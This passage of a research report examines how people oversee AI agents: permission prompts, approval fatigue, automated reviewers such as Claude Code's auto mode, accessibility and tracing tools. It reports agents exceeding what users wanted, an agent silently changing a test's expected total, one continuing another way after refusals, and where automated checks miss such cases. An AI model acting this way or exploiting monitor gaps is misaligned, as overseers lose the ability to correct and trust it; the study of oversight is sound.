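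Later that month it released Manus 2.0, whose desktop app is a workspace shared by the user and the agent. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Manus：正组建团队开发面向国内市场的产品*, the agent can make a first cut of a video and provide a timeline where the user can replace individual clips, music or text. Participants in the slides task had asked for this kind of direct editing. The company's choices suggest it sees chat as the easy way to start a task and a workspace as the better place to finish one, but product launches don't show that users understand either interface.

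### Older users and people who use screen readers

Only four of the 31 participants were 55 or older, and Shome and colleagues describe the group as relatively young and able. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) observes that researchers have focused on building better models and testing their performance, while users' experience remains underexplored. Researchers have started to test agents intended for older people, such as the phone agents in *ElderBench* (2026), but a benchmark score does not measure whether a 75-year-old can follow what an agent is doing.

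There is more evidence about blind people, who often use a screen reader, a program that turns the text and controls on a screen into speech or braille. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which eight blind people spent three weeks using OLLA, an agent built to work with screen readers. They gave it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications. The model behind it, GPT-5, carried out 52.5 percent of them successfully, which leaves roughly 600 failures, or an average of about 75 per person. The researchers later tried four other models on the same commands, and none did better.

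Newer models would probably fail less often, but the kinds of failure matter for the display. The agent sometimes picked the wrong item on the screen, lost track of a condition the user had set, or stopped at the wrong point. A sighted user might spot the wrong window opening, but a blind user depends on the interface to describe it. If the only description comes from an agent that has mistaken the failure for success, the user hears that the task is done.

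*Morae* (2025) describes a one-week study in which four blind or partially sighted people, all new to such agents, used one for everyday tasks on the web. They could follow its reasoning and actions in a numbered list. Such a list suits a screen reader, which presents text in order, so a chat has an advantage here over some dedicated interfaces. VibeTrace relies on colour and icon size, and Manus shows its computer as a live picture, so a blind user can't get this information unless the designer also supplies it as text.

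But a plain log can be tiring to hear. A sighted reader can scan 60 identical entries in a few seconds, while a listener has to step through them or jump between headings, if the designer has provided any. The separate lists of a dedicated interface would help, provided they are real text. In the invented run, a listener could hear the names of the two changed files in a few seconds, including the second, which is the one that matters.

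*Morae* presents a tool of the same name that pauses an agent when the user has a choice to make. For instance, an agent asked for the cheapest sparkling water may have to choose between a single bottle and a better-value pack. If the agent chooses without asking, a blind shopper may never learn that there was a choice. The sighted participant who wanted to be asked about hotel beds had the same problem, so pauses designed for blind users could also help sighted users.

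A familiar text box is therefore only part of what makes an agent accessible. It lets people ask for work without learning a new program, but they also need to know what they can ask for, whether the agent is stuck, what input it needs and what will happen if they interrupt. This information has to be available as text and make sense to someone who doesn't know the agent's tools. The controls have to be accessible too. If a remote browser is shown only as video, a screen reader can't read it, so a blind user can't take over even when the agent clearly asks them to.

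## Usage data on approving, watching and interrupting agents

Unlike the first-time users in the study, people using an agent on their own can approve everything, turn off the prompts or walk away. The most complete data on what they do comes from Anthropic and covers Claude Code.

Claude Code originally asked permission for every file edit and terminal command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In the invented run, this would have produced six prompts, the fourth for the edit to the test file (event 9). Users who found the prompts tiresome could turn on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking.

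### More auto-approve and more interruptions

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 used it in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions.

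Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that a rule requiring people to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily improving safety.

But people who reached 750 sessions may have liked auto-approve from the start, while more cautious people may have used Claude Code less or given it up. Everyone in the comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), gives some support to this explanation. Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers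 explained 28 percent of the variation in these ratings, and differences between kinds of work explained 2 percent. The survey cannot show whether the differences between developers come from experience.

More interruptions don't necessarily mean that users are paying closer attention, either. Suppose someone interrupts 5 percent of turns and then starts giving the agent jobs that take twice as long. If they are still as likely to interrupt in any given minute, they will now interrupt nearly 10 percent of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks could explain part of the rise. Auto-approve also removes the prompts where users could have redirected the agent without interrupting it.

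Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 percent the user had received enough help, and in another 7 percent the user wanted to take the next step themselves. A correction suggests that the user was reading the work, but a user can notice that a program has hung without reading any of it.

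The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90 percent of turns run without interrupting. This could be neglectful or sensible, since most turns last under a minute and many probably need no correction. To tell which, researchers would need to know what share of the faulty turns users interrupted.

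Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. According to Anthropic, it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, while users interrupted only slightly more often. A question from the agent gets the user's attention even if they weren't watching. However, the agent has to recognise that there is something to ask, and in the invented run it changed the test's expected total without mentioning it.

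### What developers say they do

Surveys suggest that many people watch agents, mainly to check that they are doing the right job. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent), and had changed more than they asked (51 percent). Only 34 percent had intervened because of a risky or destructive command.

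Developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful about commands. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. That difference could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy were also more likely to approve actions without close review, but did not use more safeguards. This counts against the more comforting version of Anthropic's interpretation, in which people who stop checking individual actions compensate elsewhere.

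For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 69 percent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents, and 40 percent said they let agents run with little monitoring. Respondents could choose both, and presumably some do one at work and the other on a hobby project. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read prompts carefully and 34 percent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

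This loss of attention is called approval fatigue. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a much smaller group of 16 users, of whom only three said they read prompts carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. People probably overstate their care in surveys like these, so it helps to look at what they click.

### What a 97 percent approval rate can show

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had earlier reported 93 percent. It acknowledges that most of the commands are safe but argues that such a high rate suggests many people click by reflex.

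The rate alone is weak evidence of that. Suppose users see 1,000 prompts, five of them for dangerous commands.

| What the user does | Dangerous commands refused | Safe commands refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses only the dangerous commands | 5 of 5 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Refuses the dangerous commands and 25 unhelpful ones | 5 of 5 | 25 | 97% |
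| Refuses 30 unhelpful commands and misses the danger | 0 of 5 | 30 | 97% |

When dangerous commands are rare, even a perfect reviewer approves nearly every command. The last two users have the same approval rate, although one catches every dangerous command and the other catches none.

OpenAI reports an even higher approval rate for an automated reviewer. Its Codex agent normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and has to ask before acting outside it. In a mode called Auto-review, a second agent answers these requests instead of the user. In OpenAI's own use, this second agent approved about 99 percent of them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, present this as a sign that the system does not get in people's way. If 99 percent is a reasonable rate for an automated reviewer, a 97 percent rate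 does not by itself show that a human reviewer is doing a poor job.

Anthropic's figures on people who avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. About half of active terminal users have written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules allow any program in a common language such as Python, which amounts to allowing almost anything. The 97 percent figure therefore covers only the prompts that people still see.

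### Why people reject more plans than prompts

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts, and users reject 39 percent of these plans. They refuse only 3 percent of prompts, and Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people look harder at plans. That may well be true, but the difference in rates is not enough to establish it.

A plan contains many decisions, and a fault in any one of them is a reason to send it back. Suppose a user finds 97 percent of individual steps acceptable and approves a plan only if every step is acceptable. If faults occur independently, this user would approve about 61 percent of 16-step plans (0.97 to the power of 16) and reject the other 39 percent, while being no more attentive to a plan than to a single command. The number 16 is illustrative, and real faults are not independent, but the rejection rates for plans and single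 commands would differ greatly for any plan of reasonable length.

Rejecting a plan also means something different from refusing a command. People who ask for a plan usually want to shape it, so a rejection may only be a request to revise one step. Refusing a command blocks one action without necessarily changing the agent's approach. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several of Codex's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusals.

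Some independent evidence also suggests that people intervene at the planning stage. In the public SWE-chat collection, the tool call that ends planning made up 0.1 percent of nearly two million calls but 14.7 percent of last calls. *SWE-chat* (2026) interprets this as users often interrupting just before the agent starts work. Whatever the rejection rates mean, plan review has the advantage that the agent pauses for an answer, so users can stop it without having to watch it closely. Plan review is still limited, since the plan in the invented run was sensible and the developer would have approved it.

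### One dangerous command per person

To test whether people read permission prompts, researchers need to know which prompts should be refused. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm, and the testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The firm recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran in either case. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check, a model that approves or blocks an agent's actions.

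| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the commands and the automated check stopped 89 percent. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, raising the share stopped by less than one percentage point over the check alone. The testers stopped 15 percent of the commands that the check also stopped, but only 5 percent of those it missed, where help was most needed. That 5 percent is six commands, too few to be sure of the difference. Still, a person clicking through prompts looks like a poor backup for the automated check.

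Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's block rate stayed level. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, though people who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

The testers were working in a test environment on code they did not own, so a disastrous command would not have harmed them. A developer whose own files were at risk might have read more carefully. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic makes the product and had a commercial interest in the result, because a more independent agent can do more work. These factors are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but 13.6 percent is not a reliable estimate of the rate for experienced developers on their own projects.

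The study also counted only missed dangers. The best figures on false alarms come from an earlier test, reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which the check blocked about 40 of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff (0.4 percent).

In the same test, the check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. In these misses, it usually detected the danger but misclassified something the user had said as consent. A user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed change, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic warned that the check was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The planted-command study is consistent with this warning because most of its testers were evidently not reviewing carefully.

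### When bad requests are common

People refused far more bad requests in two experiments where such requests were common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, six of them unsafe. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task.

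| Experiment | Bad requests per person | Bad requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's planted command | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Ting Yan, prompt for every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

Part of the difference is probably that people who keep seeing bad requests have reason to keep looking for them. The types of request also differed. Some in Ting Yan's experiment were easy to recognise as bad, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. Others were arguably helpful. For example, 88 percent of the people who had to approve every action let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

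The wording of the approval prompt matters too. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent later asks to send the auditor "report.csv". The request looks harmless unless the prompt shows that the file contains the full invoices.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
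|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the fall from the first row to the last is large. Results from ordinary prompts therefore understate what people can do with better information. But at 33 seconds each, 100 prompts with that information would take 55 minutes, so they are practical only if there are few of them.

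Terminal commands are especially hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Auto-approve played a part in 80 of them, and prompts that showed a command without its effect on the files played a part in 31. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever is in that file, so someone could read the prompt carefully and still not know what they were approving.

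Setting rules in advance did not stop people from approving excessive actions in Ting Yan's experiment. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the agent asked about. The share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve every action, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

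### Automated checking as the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Users who had already set a different default kept it, and large organisations could opt in. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic staff told Willison at a conference that almost everyone at the company was already using auto mode.

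In auto mode, unlike ordinary auto-approve, a model can still block an action. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. When it blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

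People now get far fewer questions. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site. The reduction at OpenAI appears to be larger still. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
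| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the automated reviewer | 720 |
| Refused by the reviewer | 7 |
| Continued by a safer route after refusal | 4 |
| Reached the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests. Most of the reduction comes from the sandbox, which spares people the other 9,280. Claude Code also has a sandbox, which cuts prompts by 84 percent, according to an Anthropic figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

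Anthropic also offers evidence from real use that auto mode prevents harm. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode.

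This comparison is much weaker than the planted-command study, because nobody assigned users to a mode at random. People may choose manual approval when the work is dangerous. One of Vorwerck's interviewees, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, turns auto mode off to work on live infrastructure and checks each call by hand. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even when manual approval works well.

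Counting only flagged sessions can also make the two modes look different when they cause the same amount of harm. Suppose auto and manual mode each had 10,000 sessions, 24 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all 24 in both. If they flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions in total, perhaps because blocked commands attract attention, 2.4 percent of the flagged sessions would be seriously harmful. If they flagged only 381 manual sessions, the share would be 6.3 percent. To find out whether the modes differ in harm, Anthropic could randomly assign willing users to each mode and count serious harm across all their sessions.

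### What is left for people to watch

The automated check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It is not designed to detect when an agent is solving the wrong problem, the error Wu and colleagues' respondents most often stepped in to correct.

In the design Anthropic described before it changed the default, reading files and editing files inside the project skip the check, because the user can review and undo edits later. So event 9 would run in auto mode with no prompt or automated review. The test runs would go to the check, but there would be no reason to block them. All six prompts in the invented run would disappear, including the one that might have shown the developer the change from $41 to $45.

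It is hard to know how much protection that prompt gave. The planted commands were dangerous in themselves, whereas event 9 is a harmless-looking edit that is wrong only because of the discount rule. The developer might have approved it, since most testers approved much worse commands. But the prompt at least showed the developer the edit before it happened. Without the prompt, the developer will see event 9 only if they happen to be watching or review the run afterwards.

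Only 20 percent of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions, although 56 percent looked at line-by-line comparisons of the code. Those who looked at these comparisons were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action.

Agents get harder to watch as people start more of them and leave them alone for longer. Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when needed. One agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes for review. The engineer still approves each comment that Claude makes on a colleague's code, and a manager at Garner Health, another Anthropic customer, has set auto mode not to approve e-mails or messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so they are not typical, but they sensibly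 make exceptions for actions that are hard to undo.

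## Which viewing tools people use

No representative survey has established which displays people use to follow or audit their agents. The evidence comes from interviews and surveys about habits, from laboratory sessions, from data on installed software, and from feature requests. These sources can easily conflict, because the same person may tell an interviewer that they check every run, study a graph closely in a laboratory because it is new, install a viewer and forget it, and request a feature they would never use.

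### What people say they check

Before designing VibeTrace, Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had used coding agents for over a year: eight software engineers, two product managers and two designers. Most reviewed a run after it had finished. Others watched the steps live when the task was ambiguous or risky.

This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but it depends on recognising a risky task in advance. Repairing one failing test looks neither ambiguous nor risky, so most of these people would probably have seen event 9 of the invented run only in a later review, if at all.

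The interviewees distrusted summaries written by agents because these often described actions without evidence that anyone could check. They preferred to see the actions and their results. They also complained that logs showed a failed command without showing what had led to it. The interviews help explain why people look at traces, but they covered only 12 experienced users, so they cannot show how common each habit is.

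Larger surveys mostly ask about supervision in general. Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed about 1,100 people in April for *Agents on a leash* (2026), and 63 percent said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. That suggests more caution than the data on auto-approve in Claude Code, but both could be accurate, because a developer who turns off approval prompts and watches the terminal may not call that autopilot.

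Survey results also differ on how many agents people run, which affects the kind of display they need. In Stack Overflow's survey, 69 percent used a single agent in their current work. Temporal (2026), a company that sells software for running agents, surveyed more than 550 engineers and engineering leaders and found that the median respondent ran five. In Temporal's survey, 81 percent used agents at least daily, compared with 37 percent in Stack Overflow's. The questions probably differed too. Stack Overflow asked whether people coordinated or monitored several agents, and a developer running five agents on unrelated tasks might have answered no.

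Among people with several specialised agents, 85 percent used agents every day, compared with 54 percent of people with one. A dashboard for several agents might therefore interest a minority of developers but cover a larger share of agents' work.

Inc. Russia reports that LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and team leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 82 percent said that staff still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code. However, 58 percent understood only the general idea of the program, and 11 percent mainly checked that the code ran and passed its tests, a check that the faulty repair in the invented run would pass.

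IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) reports that 58 percent of the 28,945 developers surveyed by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, said they had to spend more time reviewing AI output. But developers can review changed files in a code editor without opening the agent's trace, so neither survey shows how many people read traces.

A large survey can still have an unrepresentative sample. Stack Overflow's main 2026 survey had 30,903 valid responses, but they came from volunteers recruited through the site, its blog and its mailing list, according to Libnanews' *Developers*. People who visit the site often were more likely to take part, as Our World in Data notes. Nearly half of respondents trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, and 6.6 percent trusted it with important decisions. These answers suggest that people want evidence, but they can verify a result by testing it without looking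 at how the agent produced it.

### Panels used in the laboratory

Yan and colleagues recorded what eight experienced users did with VibeTrace. Each user had an agent analyse the film industry's profits and then build a web application that turned a picture into a pattern for coloured beads. Six spent most of their time in the trace panel, which contains the graph. The other two spent more than half their time in the dialogue panel, where they could read the conversation and type to the agent.

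The researchers measured time by cursor movement, which may favour the graph because users have to move the cursor over an icon to see its details but can read the dialogue with the cursor anywhere. The participants had also just watched an eight-minute video about VibeTrace's features, and the researchers had asked them to work out what the agent was doing and whether it had made errors. This gave them more reason to study the graph than someone who just wants a bead pattern.

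Time spent in a panel is also a poor measure of its value. One of the two participants who favoured the dialogue praised the graph for making it easy to find a particular step, and may have looked at it briefly before returning to the conversation. Participants generally started in the dialogue, used the overview to find the relevant part of the run and then opened the details. Yan and colleagues conclude that a graph should support the conversation, not replace it. Their participants' behaviour supports this, even though the graph made people faster and more accurate at answering set questions.

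In the first study of Magentic-UI, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noted which parts of the interface each of the 12 participants used to check the agent's work.

| Part of the interface | Participants who used it |
|---|---|
| Screenshots | 7 |
| Live view of the browser | 7 |
| Text of the trace | 6 |
| Taking over the browser | 4 |
| Code | 3 |
| Chat | 2 |

Eleven of the 12 people used screenshots, the live view or both, including all six who used the text. Pictures suited the tasks because a pizza in a shopping basket is easy to recognise. A screenshot would be less useful to a programmer checking a calculation.

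"Chat" in this count means exchanging messages with the agent, so the low figure shows that people seldom checked work by questioning the agent. Half of the participants used the text of the trace, which appears in the same scrolling column as the chat and would make up most of a plain chat interface. The study therefore does not show that people would do better without a scrolling log.

Many participants did not look far into the trace. Four concentrated on the final result, and another four investigated only when something in it looked wrong or unlikely. If people open the trace only after becoming suspicious, the warning has to be in the result itself.

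In the second study, people ranked Magentic-UI's usual trace against the three shorter summaries: the flowchart, the citations and the list of requirements. On average, they liked the usual trace least. But the eight people who also ranked the designs by how well they would support checking put the usual trace first because of its detail. Opinions varied widely, and eight people are too few to settle the order. Still, a person can prefer a short display and also want the long one available when the answer matters.

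### Editing messages and rerunning agents

Developers who build agents also need to find out why a run failed and what would have prevented it. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) interviewed five Microsoft employees who built teams of agents. These developers printed every message between the agents to the terminal, saved the output as a single text file and read it afterwards. One task could produce more than 100 messages. The developers wanted to pause a run, step through it message by message and return to the last point where it was going well.

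The researchers then built AGDebugger, which saves the state of every agent before it processes each message. For an agent that browses the web, the state includes the current page's address and scroll position. A developer can go back to an earlier message, rewrite it and let the agents continue from there, though this does not undo actions they have already taken in the outside world. An overview shows each attempt as a column of rectangles, one for each message, so the developer can see where two attempts diverge.

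In the first part of the study, six people looked for errors in two failed runs. They used AGDebugger for one run and a reduced version, without the overview or the ability to go back, for the other. They were asked only to describe the errors and suggest fixes, but all six edited at least one message when they could. Five preferred the full version, although their descriptions of the errors were equally good with both. Reading took about ten of the 15 minutes allowed for each run, so it was still most of the work even with the new controls.

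Eight other people then had 30 minutes to steer a failed run towards the correct answer. One task was to find the New York Yankees player with the most walks in the 1977 season and report his number of at-bats. The web agent had misread a table of statistics, and one participant told it to sort the table by walks and use the first row.

| Function of AGDebugger | What the eight participants did | Average rating out of 5 |
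|---|---|---|
| Going back and editing a message | All used it, making 24 edits in total | 4.9 |
| Overview of the attempts | Used it to find their place in long runs | 4.1 |
| Sending new messages | The paper gives no count | 4.1 |
| Changing an agent's settings | Nobody used it | Not rated |

Fourteen of the 24 edits made an instruction more specific, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Participants avoided the agents' settings because they were afraid of breaking something they did not understand.

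The researchers had asked participants to steer the agents in this part, so these edits are weak evidence of what people would choose to do. The edits in the first part are better evidence because nobody had required them. Only two of the eight participants got the right answer, so a high rating did not mean success. It was often hard to tell whether an edit had worked, because a model may respond differently to the same message.

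All 14 participants worked at one technology company and had experience with language models. Someone using an agent to plan a holiday is unlikely to rewrite the messages its helper agents send one another, but they might still make a simpler change, such as going back to the choice of hotel and asking for two beds.

### Viewers that developers install

Several free programs add a display to agents that developers already use. Zhao and colleagues describe two of them, Agent Flow and Munder Difflin, in their paper on AgentGUI, their own dashboard.

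| Program | What it adds to a terminal | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flow | A live graph that branches when the agent makes tool calls or starts helper agents | Correcting the agent, which has to happen elsewhere |
| Munder Difflin | A cartoon office that brings several agents' sessions together and coordinates them | Reading each agent's ordinary terminal output |
| AgentGUI | The same set of views for agents from different makers, with file previews and a box for redirecting a run | Deciding which view to open and what to check |

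AgentGUI can also assign a second model to audit an agent's work. This model turns the task into a list of criteria, looks for evidence in the trace and files, and prompts the agent to continue if something is missing.

There are no representative figures on how many people use these programs. Zhao and colleagues report no adoption figures for any of the three. Yan and colleagues invited their eight expert users to continue using VibeTrace in their own work. They describe projects by two of these users, but do not report how many continued or for how long.

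GitHub's public star counts would not fill this gap. Many developers share such programs on the site, where starring a project works like bookmarking it. People can star a viewer without installing it, and the star remains if they try it once and lose interest.

Download counts are a closer measure of use, but they can still overstate it. If 200 people install a viewer and each copy automatically downloads ten updates, the total is 2,200 downloads, even if only 20 people still open the viewer. Automated test machines can also add downloads without anyone looking at a trace. A better measure would be the share of an agent's runs in which someone opened the viewer.

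Low usage of dedicated displays could reflect the trouble of setting them up rather than dislike. Several of VibeTrace's expert users said that setting it up was a bigger obstacle than using it. The researchers have since reduced installation to a single command. A view that comes with the agent needs no separate setup, so more people may try it even if it is no better.

Usage figures for a whole product don't show which of its views people use. In JetBrains' survey, 39 percent used Claude Code and 16 percent used Codex. A Codex user might work in a terminal, a code editor or the desktop app, and someone with the desktop app might never open the pane that shows file changes.

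### Tracing software for organisations

A company that runs agents for thousands of customers cannot have someone read every session. It may use tracing software, also known as observability software, which collects records from many runs in one place. Engineers can then search for failures, compare costs or reconstruct a run after a complaint. Customers usually don't see these records, so they may still be unable to check the work they asked for.

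This software is good at answering questions such as how often requests to AI models fail and why. Datadog's *AI Is Hitting Operational Limits as Companies Rush to Scale* (2026) reports that about 5 percent of requests failed among the thousands of customers whose data the company analysed, and that capacity limits caused nearly 60 percent of those failures. Such figures help an engineer decide whether to buy more capacity, but they cover only Datadog customers.

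In its main 2025 survey, Stack Overflow (2025) asked people who used or developed agents which tools they had used to monitor or secure those agents, and received 2,689 answers.

| Tool | Main purpose | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grafana and Prometheus | Collecting and charting measurements from software of any kind | 43% |
| Sentry | Reporting errors in software of any kind | 32% |
| LangSmith | Tracing language models and agents | 13% |
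| Langfuse | Tracing language models and agents | 9% |

Most of these developers adapted tools they already knew. That saves effort, but a tool designed to detect crashes may record a run as healthy even when the agent has done the wrong thing.

The percentages probably overstate how common monitoring was. The published answers do not include "none", and more people (8,323 in total) answered a similar question about ready-made agents and assistants. If the others skipped the monitoring question because they used no such tool, the share using Grafana and Prometheus would be about 14 percent instead of 43 percent. Some may have skipped it for other reasons, so the true share could be anywhere between those figures.

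Interest seems to have grown since then. In Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey, more people wanted to use most of the tracing tools than had used them. The size of the gap is uncertain because the article's text and charts give different percentages. For Sentry, the most popular tool, the share who wanted to use it is 29 percent in the text and 48 percent in the chart.

Several companies that sell monitoring software have published surveys showing that organisations need more of it. The companies have a commercial interest in this finding, but the details are still informative. Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026) reports that 47 percent of the people building agents at large organisations could easily trace a failure from start to finish. Most of the others had to combine several tools and logs or do much of the tracing by hand. Builders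 also often learned of problems from customer complaints (52 percent).

Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) describes a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff by Splunk, which also sells such tools. About half said their monitoring tools were not built to watch AI. In 38 percent of cases, the organisation had not decided who was responsible for a misbehaving agent. A better display would not solve that second problem, because its warnings would be of little use if nobody had the job of reading them.

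Even estimates of how many organisations monitor agents at all depend on who the seller surveyed. Under30CEO's *AI Agent Monitoring Gap* puts the figure at 44 percent, based on a survey of 2,575 people by New Relic, which also sells monitoring software. This figure cannot be compared directly with Monte Carlo's because "monitoring" could mean anything from an alert when a service stops to a complete trace of every run.

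Keeping complete traces is also expensive. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents verify new customers' identities and collect their credit histories. Storing every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical at a bank's scale, and several companies may hold different parts of the record. If the bank discards details to save money, an auditor may later lack the one needed to explain a decision.

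### What people ask makers to add

Requests show what some users want, but not how many would use it. Some Claude Code users, for instance, demanded file names in its display, but those who were satisfied with the display or had never noticed it had no reason to write.

Most survey respondents say they want AI to explain its reasoning or identify its sources. TechRadar's *Almost all developers want AI help* reports that 95 percent of developers in research by Grafana Labs wanted AI to explain its reasoning so that they could check it. ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026) reports that 78.7 percent of respondents to Stack Overflow's main 2026 survey said it was important for AI to identify its sources when they judged its code or technical answers. It is easier to say yes in a survey than to spend time reading an explanation on every run.

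People make more specific requests while using a tool. In the first Magentic-UI study, five of the 12 participants wanted the important parts of screenshots highlighted. Four wanted to return to a faulty step, correct it and continue from there, much as users can in AGDebugger and VibeTrace. Four also wanted to be able to suggest an alternative when asked for approval, because accepting or rejecting was too limiting.

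A tool that users ask for may not help them. One participant in that study asked for a diagram of the agent's steps, but in the second study, people caught fewer errors with a flowchart than with the other two summaries. On average, they also ranked it last of the four displays for checking an agent's work.

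## Simple displays for most users and detailed ones for experts

Until version 2.1.20, released on 27 January 2026, Claude Code listed every file the agent read and how many lines it had looked at. Anthropic then replaced these entries with counts such as "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern". Some users asked for the file names back, and the argument that followed shows how hard it is to choose one display for everyone.

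### From file names to counts

Sawers (2026), in *Claude Code hid file-access data*, shows the two displays side by side. The older one lists the files by name: package.json, tsconfig.json and README.md. The newer one gives only the number of files, and the user has to press a key to see their names. Sawers writes for Tessl, which makes tools for coding agents, but the account agrees with the original posts.

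In that day's release note about these lines, Anthropic explained that "Reading" would change to "Read" once the agent had finished, but did not mention that the names were gone.

In the invented run, events 4 and 5 would have become "Read 2 files". The counts covered reads and searches, so the edit at event 9 would presumably have kept its own line.

Developers complained on GitHub, and a blogger using the name Yoshi wrote a post titled "Claude Code is Being Dumbed Down". In February the argument reached Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied under the name bcherny. He defended the shorter display as the default but accepted that Anthropic had "missed the mark for a subset of our users".

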